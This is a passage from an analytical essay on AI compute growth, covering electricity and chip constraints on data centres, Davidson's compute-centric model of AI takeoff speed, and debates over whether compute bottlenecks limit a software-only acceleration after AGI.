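Data centres could avoid part of the wait by using less power at peak times, since most grid equipment has spare capacity the rest of the year. According to Ostrovsky, if they cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down for 22 hours, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. Like reallocation, this would make use of capacity that already exists. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy.

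Developers who can't wait for a grid connection mostly turn to gas, but gas turbines are scarce too. By July, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026), and at the end of September it had 122 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved (GE Vernova, 2026). Siemens Energy's customers wait three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). Utilities and factories also buy these turbines, so AI companies could get theirs sooner by outbidding them.

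Data centre operators can afford to pay much more for electricity. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a data centre costs about $29 billion per gigawatt, or about $7 billion a year if it lasts four years. Electricity for each gigawatt costs about $500 million a year, at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Tripling the price of power would raise the total annual cost by only 13%.

Some companies put smaller turbines beside the data centre. When Colossus 1 opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines, according to Works in Progress. xAI has since installed turbines at Colossus 2 that can support about 900 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI reports. Few other companies have built on-site gas power at that scale. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage, partly because demand from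 AI data centres changes faster than gas plants can easily match. Batteries can smooth out those swings. Turbines also pollute the air, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed them.

Solar power with batteries avoids the turbine shortage and the grid. Solar panels in Texas produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so supplying one gigawatt around the clock takes about 5 gigawatts of panels, plus perhaps 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. At an assumed $1.20 per watt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, including installation, that comes to $10.5 billion, about a third of the data centre's cost. Crews can build a solar farm in a year or two. The main drawbacks are the land, over 100 square kilometres for each gigawatt supplied, and the need for a backup in long spells of cloudy weather.

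Nuclear power will come too late to matter much if AGI arrives this decade. Data centre operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts from small reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, but most depend on designs that nobody has yet built in large numbers.

New power plants and data centres also need transformers, which change the voltage, to connect to the grid. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, the wait for a transformer has risen from 24–30 months before the AI boom to four or five years. The paper also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centres planned for 2026 have been delayed or cancelled.

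### The United States and China

China has far less trouble with electricity. Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology who toured the country's AI centres in 2025, found that people there treated power as a solved problem, according to Fortune (2025). Azhar notes that China added 355 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, while the United States added 29. In 2025 China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar alone, compared with 53 gigawatts of generation and storage in the United States, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

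Wind and solar plants don't run at full capacity. If Chinese plants produce a sixth of their rated capacity on average, the 434 gigawatts supply about 70. Two years of construction at that pace would still more than cover the 115 gigawatts in the efficient version of the tenfold example. China also often gets a nuclear reactor from approval to operation in seven years or less, while the most recent American reactors took over a decade. American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, as Anthropic points out, so American utilities had little reason to stay good at building.

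China has plenty of power but lacks chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power but only as much compute as 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. China's power supply lets it run inefficient chips, but can't make up for the chips it is unable to make or buy.

### Do lead times grow with scale?

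In 2025 Epoch AI argued that delays like these would soon slow compute growth. It identified what an AI company would have to wait for, depending on how much the company wanted to invest.

| Investment in compute | What the company waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
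| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in investment.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth in about 2030. That is a 67-fold increase, so if the lead time grows by a year for each tenfold increase in compute, it would be only 1.8 years longer by the time OpenAI reached $1 trillion, which suggests 2032. Epoch AI's date is 2035 because it lets the delays accumulate.

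The delays accumulate because investors are cautious. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until products built with it show a return, and only then pay for the next. If investors ordered several increases at once, the delays would overlap. Epoch AI is fairly confident about the direction of the effect but says it might be half as large.

Investors have since been bolder than this. The cloud providers are doubling their investment in 2026, well before anyone knows how much the equipment will earn. A working AGI would probably make investors bolder still.

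Building in phases also weakens the argument. Abilene had several buildings in operation while crews were still finishing others, so its investors could earn revenue before the whole site was complete. In 2025 Epoch AI cited Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as an example of a long lead time, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to reach its planned 1,632 megawatts of IT power in 2028. The fastest case is Colossus 1, which xAI built in 122 days.

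A company can also build at several sites at once. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt site can take two years or less to build. Building ten at once takes no longer than building one if there are enough turbines, transformers and electricians for all ten. Training a single model across several sites is harder. Ostrovsky notes that training a frontier model might take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 that the largest American power plant can generate, and expects companies to link distant data centres by fibre-optic cable if they need to. The size of a project therefore matters less than Epoch AI's table suggests, but equipment suppliers still need time to expand, even if the orders are spread across many sites.

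### What AGI could speed up

Paperwork and studies take up more than half of the wait for a grid connection. According to Works in Progress, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, and power plants that connected that year had waited 55 months from their request. The two figures cover different projects, but they suggest that construction takes about 21 months. An AGI could run the simulations for these studies in days and redo them whenever an applicant withdrew. It could also design sites, prepare permit applications and schedule computing jobs around the hours of peak demand.

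AGI couldn't approve its own permits. Governments set the periods for public comment and decide who goes first in the queue, and local opponents can go to court. A government that wanted to speed this up could change many of these rules without AGI. Companies already look for places with easier rules. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

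Transformer factories are slow to expand. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. AGI could help such factories produce more with their existing machines, but new production lines and transmission lines would still take years. Data centres also take time to fit out, and Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first working chips.

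### Power or chips after AGI

Compute per square millimetre of chip has improved about 1.35-fold a year, and compute per watt about 1.4-fold. New chips therefore draw about as much power per square millimetre as old ones, so the power that each year's new AI chips need grows about as fast as their total area.

Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. If the stock of compute grows 2.6-fold in 2026 and efficiency improves 1.4-fold, the total rises to 56 gigawatts, of which the chips sold in 2026 need about 26. At the present rate of growth, the chips sold in 2027 will need about 46. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, when AI has taken most of the advanced chip capacity that other products can give up, the chip area for AI then grows only as fast as the fabs do. The table compares fab growth of 18% a year, the Samsung engineer's highest estimate, with a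 tenfold expansion over five years, again assuming 70% use.

| Year after AGI | New average power needed that year, fabs growing 18% a year | The same, fabs growing tenfold in five years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 38 GW | 51 GW |
| Third | 53 GW | 127 GW |
| Fifth | 74 GW | 317 GW |

In the first year, the supply of chips would probably limit growth in computing power more than electricity would. New fabs take years to build, so even the 51 gigawatts couldn't be reached in that time, and most of the power plants and data centres for that year's chips would already be under construction. Chips that move to AI research from other work in the same data centre need no new power. Some new chips would wait for electricity, as some surely do now. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, the gap between the chips sold and the chips running at the end of 2025 corresponds to a delay of three to six months.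 Shipping and installation could largely explain that delay, so the gap doesn't show a severe power shortage.

By the third year, whether power or chips are the tighter limit depends on where companies want to build. The slower case requires 76 gigawatts of new capacity that year. If two thirds of it were in the United States, AI would need about 50 gigawatts there, nearly as much as all the generation and storage the country added in 2025. Power could easily be the tighter limit there. Worldwide, chips would still be scarcer, because companies can build where more power is available and can afford expensive sources such as solar with batteries.

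If fabs grow slowly, chips remain the limit in the fifth year. The world would have to add 74 gigawatts for AI and roughly 95 for everything else, so total consumption would grow a little over 5% a year, a rate the United States reached between the 1950s and 1970s. If fabs grew tenfold, AI would need more than three times the world's present yearly growth in electricity, and electricity supply might limit AI's growth for a time. But an economy that could build fabs that quickly could presumably also build solar panels, batteries and transformers quickly, since they are much easier to make than leading-edge chips.

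## Turning room for growth into a takeoff speed

The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast compute can grow. Estimating the speed of AI progress also requires knowing how much more compute a better AI needs and how much improved algorithms contribute. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed method so far for combining these factors.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, so nearly all of it comes before AGI. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output,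 a fifth of what employers pay for labour. He expects AI's abilities to go from 20% to 100% in about three years, while firms would take about ten to hand over nearly all of the work.

### A distance and a speed

Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The speed is the growth of the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × price-performance × spending on the run

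Software here means how many operations with 2020 algorithms one operation is worth today. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

*g*(effective compute) = *g*(software) + *g*(price-performance) + *g*(spending)

This works only with continuous growth rates, where growth at rate *g* for *t* years multiplies a quantity by *e*^(*gt*). In an example from the full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% and the other two at 40% each. The total is 110%, at which a quantity triples each year, and a millionfold increase takes ln 1,000,000 / 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years.

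The distance is the effective compute gap, which is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train AI at the 20% mark. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest a smaller one. A 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large, which is 24 successive increases of 10%, would add about 120 points. Training a model ten times as large takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute, so a gap of that size would be one or two orders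 of magnitude.

Davidson admits that extrapolating from brains is heroic. The extrapolation also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. AI might therefore do a fifth of all work long before it can do the rest. But firms find it hard to automate only part of a job, so AI that can take over a fifth of the tasks without much reorganisation may be nearly good enough to take over all of them.

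### The eight-year estimate

Davidson splits spending on the largest run into the world's total spending on computer chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. He expects both to grow faster once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, which he assumes will happen when AI could automate 6% of tasks. The table gives the growth rates after that point. He expects price-performance to improve slowly at first and then faster, so the table gives the average rate implied by his totals.

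| Component | Growth rate while the share is rising | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 31% | 31% |
| Price-performance | about 37% | about 37% |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 22% |
| Largest run's share of chips | 72% | 0% |
| Total | 162% | 90% |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At a continuous growth rate of 72%, the share doubles every year. Davidson also describes the share as tripling every year, but that would require a rate of 110% and doesn't fit his totals.

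In Davidson's model, world spending on chips doubles about every three years. He based this rate on semiconductor revenue growth, the time it takes to build a fab, and how fast munitions production expanded in wartime. He caps spending on a single training run at about 1% of world GDP, but in his simulations AGI typically arrives before spending reaches that cap.

Suppose the share can rise tenfold before it reaches its limit. This takes 3.2 years, during which effective compute grows by 2.2 orders of magnitude. The remaining 1.8 take about four and a half years at the slower rate, so crossing the whole gap takes about eight years. A shortcut is to subtract the one order of magnitude that the share contributes and divide the rest by the slower rate:

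(4 − 1) / 0.4 = 7.5 years

If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, crossing it would take 2 / 0.7, or about three years, and the share would still be rising at the end.

### What the full model adds

The eight-year estimate assumes that people use the new AI only for demonstrations. The full model first adds delays and bottlenecks in human investment, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. It then lets AI do part of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy, which shortens takeoff to about five years.

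When AI takes over a fraction *x* of the tasks in an activity, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − *x*). Plentiful AIs can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit total output. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − *x*)³. Automating half of the tasks therefore raises output by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three quarters raises it by a factor of 4 to 64.

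Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy uses a simple calculation to explain why automation makes takeoff about two and a half times faster. The fraction of tasks still left to people, *u*, falls from 0.8 to zero during takeoff. If it falls at a constant speed of 1, takeoff lasts 0.8 units of time. If it falls at a speed of 1 / *u*, because people concentrate on the tasks that are left, takeoff lasts 0.8² / 2 = 0.32 units.

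Automation also raises spending by making the economy grow faster. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

Most of the inputs are guesses, so Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. He redrew any set of values that implied existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This excluded cases where AGI is easy to build and the gap is wide. Excluding them lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduced the median takeoff to about three years. A tenth of the runs gave a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, and another tenth gave one longer than 12.5 years.

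Davidson lists the seven inputs that affect takeoff speed most. The growth of spending isn't one of them, but the first on his list, the amount of compute needed to train AGI, affects takeoff speed partly through spending.

### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

If AGI is easy to build, AI passes the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Developers can then raise that share quickly by taking chips from other uses. If AGI is hard to build, developers will already have raised the share most of the way to its limit before AI reaches the 20% mark. From then on, they have to wait for new fabs, better chips and better algorithms.

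With a gap of two orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts about three years at Davidson's rates if the largest run's share of chips can still rise a hundredfold, and five years if the share can't rise at all. If developers could raise the share tenfold every year instead of twofold, takeoff would last about 1.4 years (2 / 1.4). In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that such rapid increases play a central part in takeoffs of less than a year.

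If AGI is easy to train, that also limits the gap, which can't be wider than the distance from existing AI to AGI. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. He also gave probabilities assuming a median of 10³¹, which is 100,000 times smaller.

| Length of takeoff | Probability if AGI takes about 10³⁶ operations | Probability if AGI takes about 10³¹ operations |
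|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These are his personal estimates, which allow for things the model leaves out. In the simulations alone, the lower requirement moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Earlier AGI therefore goes with a faster takeoff, which supports the commenter's objection to Altman's claim. The comparison is inexact, because Altman was writing about the time after AGI.

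Davidson also found a connection in the opposite direction. If AGI needs a fixed amount of compute but the gap is wider, AI reaches the 20% mark and starts to speed up research sooner. AGI then arrives earlier, after a longer takeoff. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. Takeoff therefore tends to be fast if AGI is early because it needs little compute, but slow if AGI is early because weaker AI helped to build it.

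### Objections to the model

The connection between a slow takeoff and an early AGI holds only if nothing else changes, and critics doubt that one factor would change alone in the real world. For example, if firms find it hard to fit AI into their work, the takeoff would be slower, but AI would also help less with research, so AGI might come later. The share-of-chips result is more robust because it requires only that developers can take chips from other uses and that larger runs produce better AI.

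The model's code also links the compute requirements of tasks that may have little to do with each other. How far it places a task below the 20% mark is proportional to the gap between that mark and AGI. Suppose someone decides that AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than they had thought but leaves the 20% mark where it was. The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls from 1/27 to 1/316 of the amount needed for 20%. Investors in the model then wake up about two and a half years earlier, although there is no new evidence about the easy tasks.

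The model leaves out companies' incentives to invest in research and large training runs. Davidson called this "a significant weakness of the report", and it is the most serious omission for spending headroom. Spending rises at rates he chose by hand, so the model can't show how high spending would go or whether AGI would raise the ceiling. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed Epoch AI's GATE model, thought it better captured how AI earns money that then pays for new fabs. But GATE's planner invests far more than real companies do, so including incentives doesn't guarantee realistic spending.

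Another disputed input is how much faster research goes when more people or AIs work on it at once. With Davidson's setting of 0.7, doubling the effort makes research about 1.6 times as fast. With an extreme setting of 0.1, doubling the effort would make research only 7% faster. Even that change would delay full automation by only five years, from 2040 to 2045, with his other best guesses unchanged.

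The model also leaves out training data, which may be harder to increase than compute, and the time developers need to put new AI to use. Davidson allowed for such frictions by making takeoff about 30% longer in general. But he also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent.

### What has happened since 2023

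Davidson's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares his assumptions and Cotra's with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters were fairly close on price-performance and on companies' willingness to spend. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and efficiency actually rose 200% a year, which means it tripled. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected.

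In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and got a date of about 2030 for AGI. The faster trends alone brought the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's assumption that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the work in AI research, which is much harder to check than the trends. This assumption lowered the compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

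Total spending has also risen faster than in Davidson's model, where world spending on chips doubles every three years even after the wake-up. The nine largest cloud providers are doubling their investment in 2026 alone. The two measures differ because Davidson counted chips of every kind, but AI now drives much of the growth in both.

Investors also didn't wait for a clear signal. Automating 6% of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year, far more than AI companies earn. AI may already be able to do that much work, since the definition counts work that firms could automate but haven't. Still, spending has risen every year since 2023, which looks more like investors responding gradually than the single switch in the model.

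Spending is still far below the cap of 1% of world GDP. In 2026 that cap is $1.28 trillion, more than the nine cloud providers' entire capital expenditure. A training run on the whole Abilene site would cost less than a 500th of that. A developer would run out of chips long before reaching the cap.

### How much further the share can rise

In 2023 Davidson estimated that the largest run's share of the world's chips could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude. He expected the remaining room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030. The share can rise if AI takes a larger part of all chips, or if the largest run takes a larger part of the AI chips. AI has already taken most of the chips it could take from other products, at least on the most advanced production lines.

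Nobody publishes the share of AI chips used by the largest training run, but a rough estimate is possible. The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025 and uses Epoch AI's growth rates to estimate the stock of chips in other years.

| Training run or fleet | Size in H100-equivalents | World stock of AI chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 7,000 | 0.3–0.6 million | 1–2% |
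| Grok 4, 2025 | 140,000 | 12 million | 1% |
| Whole Abilene site, late 2026 | 1.02 million | 52 million | 2% |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 20 million | 9% |

The size for Grok 4 is the number of H100s that could do its 5 × 10²⁶ operations in three and a half months at 40% of their theoretical speed. The Abilene row is for a run that would use the entire site, which nobody is known to have done. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the size of OpenAI's fleet from the electrical capacity the company disclosed, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

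On these figures, the largest run uses 1–2% of the world's AI chips, about the same as in 2022, so training runs have grown mainly because the stock of AI chips has grown. This conflicts somewhat with Epoch AI's longer trends, in which the largest runs grow about 1.5 times as fast as the stock. The trends cover different years, though, and undisclosed runs may have used a larger share.

OpenAI would have had to stop everything else it did to reach a share of about 9%. If 10% is the practical limit, the share can grow another five- to tenfold, or 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude. A government that seized every AI chip in the world could raise it by up to two orders of magnitude. The room for growth has therefore already shrunk to about what Davidson expected for 2030.

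### The simple version with present figures

Readers can rerun the eight-year calculation by converting each component's yearly growth factor to orders of magnitude with a base-10 logarithm, adding up the results and dividing the gap by the total. The table uses the threefold software growth from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and the 1.4-fold price-performance growth from *Slowdown After 2028*. Spending grows 1.6-fold a year, as TrendForce expects for 2027, and the share grows 1.5-fold, as in Epoch AI's longer trends. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it grows only as fast as the world economy.

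| Component | Yearly growth factor | Orders of magnitude per year | With spending at its ceiling | With spending and share at their limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Price-performance | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| World spending on AI compute | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest run's share of AI chips | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
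| Years to cross four orders of magnitude | | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

The gap now takes about four years to cross instead of eight. Spending and the share could both keep growing for roughly that long. Spending could grow at this pace for four and a half years before reaching a ceiling of 5% of world GDP, and a fivefold rise in the share would take four years. With a ceiling of 2%, spending would stop growing after 2.3 years, and takeoff would last 4.4 years.

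If spending and the share were both already at their limits, takeoff would last about six years, only about 50% longer than with the headroom available. Headroom mattered more in Davidson's original figures, where the rising share supplied almost half of the growth and software only a fifth. Software now supplies nearly half. The table assumes, though, that algorithms keep improving threefold a year even if developers no longer get more compute to test them on.

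The four-year estimate starts from the 20% mark. AI may already be past that mark by late 2026, but nobody has measured how many tasks firms could automate within a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each order of magnitude AI has already gained beyond the mark shortens the remaining time by a year.

The result also leaves out the delays and automation that turned Davidson's eight years into five. If they shortened the new estimate in the same proportion, it would fall from four years to two and a half. But AI already helps with research, so the threefold growth in software may include some of the effect of automation, in which case the correction would count that part twice.

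### Applying the method after AGI

Davidson's gap ends at AGI, so the first step is to replace it with the gap between AGI and AI that far surpasses people. Nobody has good evidence for how much more effective compute it would take to cross that gap, so one has to assume a figure.

Software would improve faster than it does now, because AGIs would be doing the research. Davidson expects the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take a month or less, and his best guess is that superintelligence follows within a year. That depends on how far software can improve without more compute.

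The largest training run is also too narrow a measure after AGI. The compute that runs the AGIs counts as well, so the relevant quantity is all the compute the developer can use for research. The distance is then the sum of the gains from reallocation, expansion and software:

*D* = log₁₀ *R* + (*c* + *s*) × *t*

Here *D* is the distance in orders of magnitude, *R* is the one-time gain from reallocation, and *t* is the time needed. *c* is the growth of compute through expansion and *s* is the growth of software, both in orders of magnitude per year.

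Suppose the distance is two orders of magnitude. A government project quadruples its compute by pooling private companies' chips, as in Berg and Ho's estimate. Compute then grows 2.15-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier for slightly faster fab construction and chip design that is twice as fast as usual.

| Software progress | Time with fixed compute | Time with reallocation and expansion |
|---|---|---|
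| Present pace | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Ten times the present pace | 5 months | 3 months |

Additional compute saves two and a half years if software keeps improving at its present pace, but less than two months if software improves ten times as fast. In the faster case, nearly all of the saving comes from reallocation.

The spending ceiling hardly matters in this example because fab capacity would limit growth first. Chip area grows 18% a year, so at constant prices spending would too. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, spending would take more than three years to reach even the ceiling of 2% of world GDP.

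An AGI that takes fewer operations to train also starts with fewer copies. Davidson assumed that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, again with 2020 algorithms. A four-month training run lasts about 10⁷ seconds, so the computers that performed *T* training operations can then run *T* / 10²³ copies. A training run of 10³⁶ operations would allow ten trillion copies, one of 10³¹ would allow 100 million, and one of 10²⁸ would allow 100,000. Davidson warned that if AGI needs less than 10²⁸ operations to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much.

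Training runs have already passed that level. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁹ operations. An AGI trained at that scale would start with about a million copies, compared with the tens of thousands of people that Davidson counted in frontier software research. It would have fewer copies than a later AGI that needed more compute, but probably enough to speed up research from the start.

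## Checking whether compute is what limits progress

In the example of a government project that pools private companies' chips, extra compute saved far less time when software improved quickly. A low spending ceiling would therefore slow progress after AGI only if AGIs can't improve algorithms quickly on the chips they already have. Researchers disagree about whether AGIs can do this, mostly because they disagree about how much AI research depends on large experiments.

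### Three uses of compute after AGI

A company with AGI would need compute to run the AGIs that do its research, to run their experiments and to train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of compute for each use as a separate bottleneck. All three uses draw on the same chips, but a fixed total amount of compute would affect them differently.

If the company can't get more chips, it can run more AI researchers only by reducing the computation each one needs. An algorithm that halves that computation lets the same chips run twice as many copies.

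Researchers test most ideas by training small models with and without them. Better algorithms reduce the compute these tests need. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so the company also needs tests close to full size. If one of these larger tests takes 1% of the company's chips for a week, it will still take 1% after the algorithms improve.

A lack of new machines most directly limits the training of successor models. On the same machines, a training run ten times as large takes ten times as long, or about three years instead of three and a half months. The company would have to rely on better algorithms and data to make its next model smarter.

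### When better algorithms are enough

AI has already improved the algorithms behind AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. In a software-only acceleration, AGIs would do this on a much larger scale. The better algorithms they found would let the same chips run more AGIs, which would find further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last.

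Davidson measures the returns to software research by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1, the second doubling needs twice as much research as the first, which twice as many researchers finish in another year. If *r* is 2, it needs only 1.41 times as much and takes eight and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much and takes two years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

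| Returns, *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |

Progress on fixed hardware therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. All five doublings take under three years in the first row and 31 years in the last row.

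Nobody knows *r* precisely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an earlier survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which found that returns might be high enough for acceleration but that the evidence was mixed. Past software progress may also be a poor guide to what is possible on fixed hardware. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter estimates of that progress almost tenfold. Much of the measured gain may come from better training data, or from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. A company that couldn't enlarge its runs would miss some of the gains from those changes.

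The example also leaves out an effect that would speed up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that better AI both gives more research per unit of compute and takes over tasks that only people could do before. But the paper's model doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training, which are the main reason to doubt that software alone is enough.

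### Why experiments might hold research back

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research however many researchers there are. When it is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

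Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula to calculate the limit. If compute is *K* times and labour *L* times its present level, and the two count equally, the speed of software progress relative to today is

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

The table holds compute at its present level, so *K* is 1.

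| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and physical capital elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI cited 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that, at a value like this, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

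Whitfill and Wu show how the returns needed for a software-only acceleration, *r*, depend on σ. If σ is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour and compute count equally, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only 1.41, so *r* has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

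### Opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

The first model measures research compute in arithmetic operations and gives σ = 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. It gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

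The two models lead to different explanations of the same spending. The first uses the price of an operation, which fell while companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, so they seem to have been substituting compute for labor. The second uses the price of a near-full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. By that measure, companies seem to have spent more on compute because it became more expensive and they couldn't do without it.

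The second estimate is especially weak. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of large experiments constant, which they warn could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices, and errors in the training compute data push it down.

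The first estimate varies a lot too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the other estimates are above it. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because at 0.89 the formula's speed limit is still around 300 times the present pace. Companies may also have bought more compute because larger models worked so well, regardless of its price relative to salaries.

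Neither number deserves much confidence, because the data are rough and cover so few companies. The useful finding is that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

### Forethought's reply

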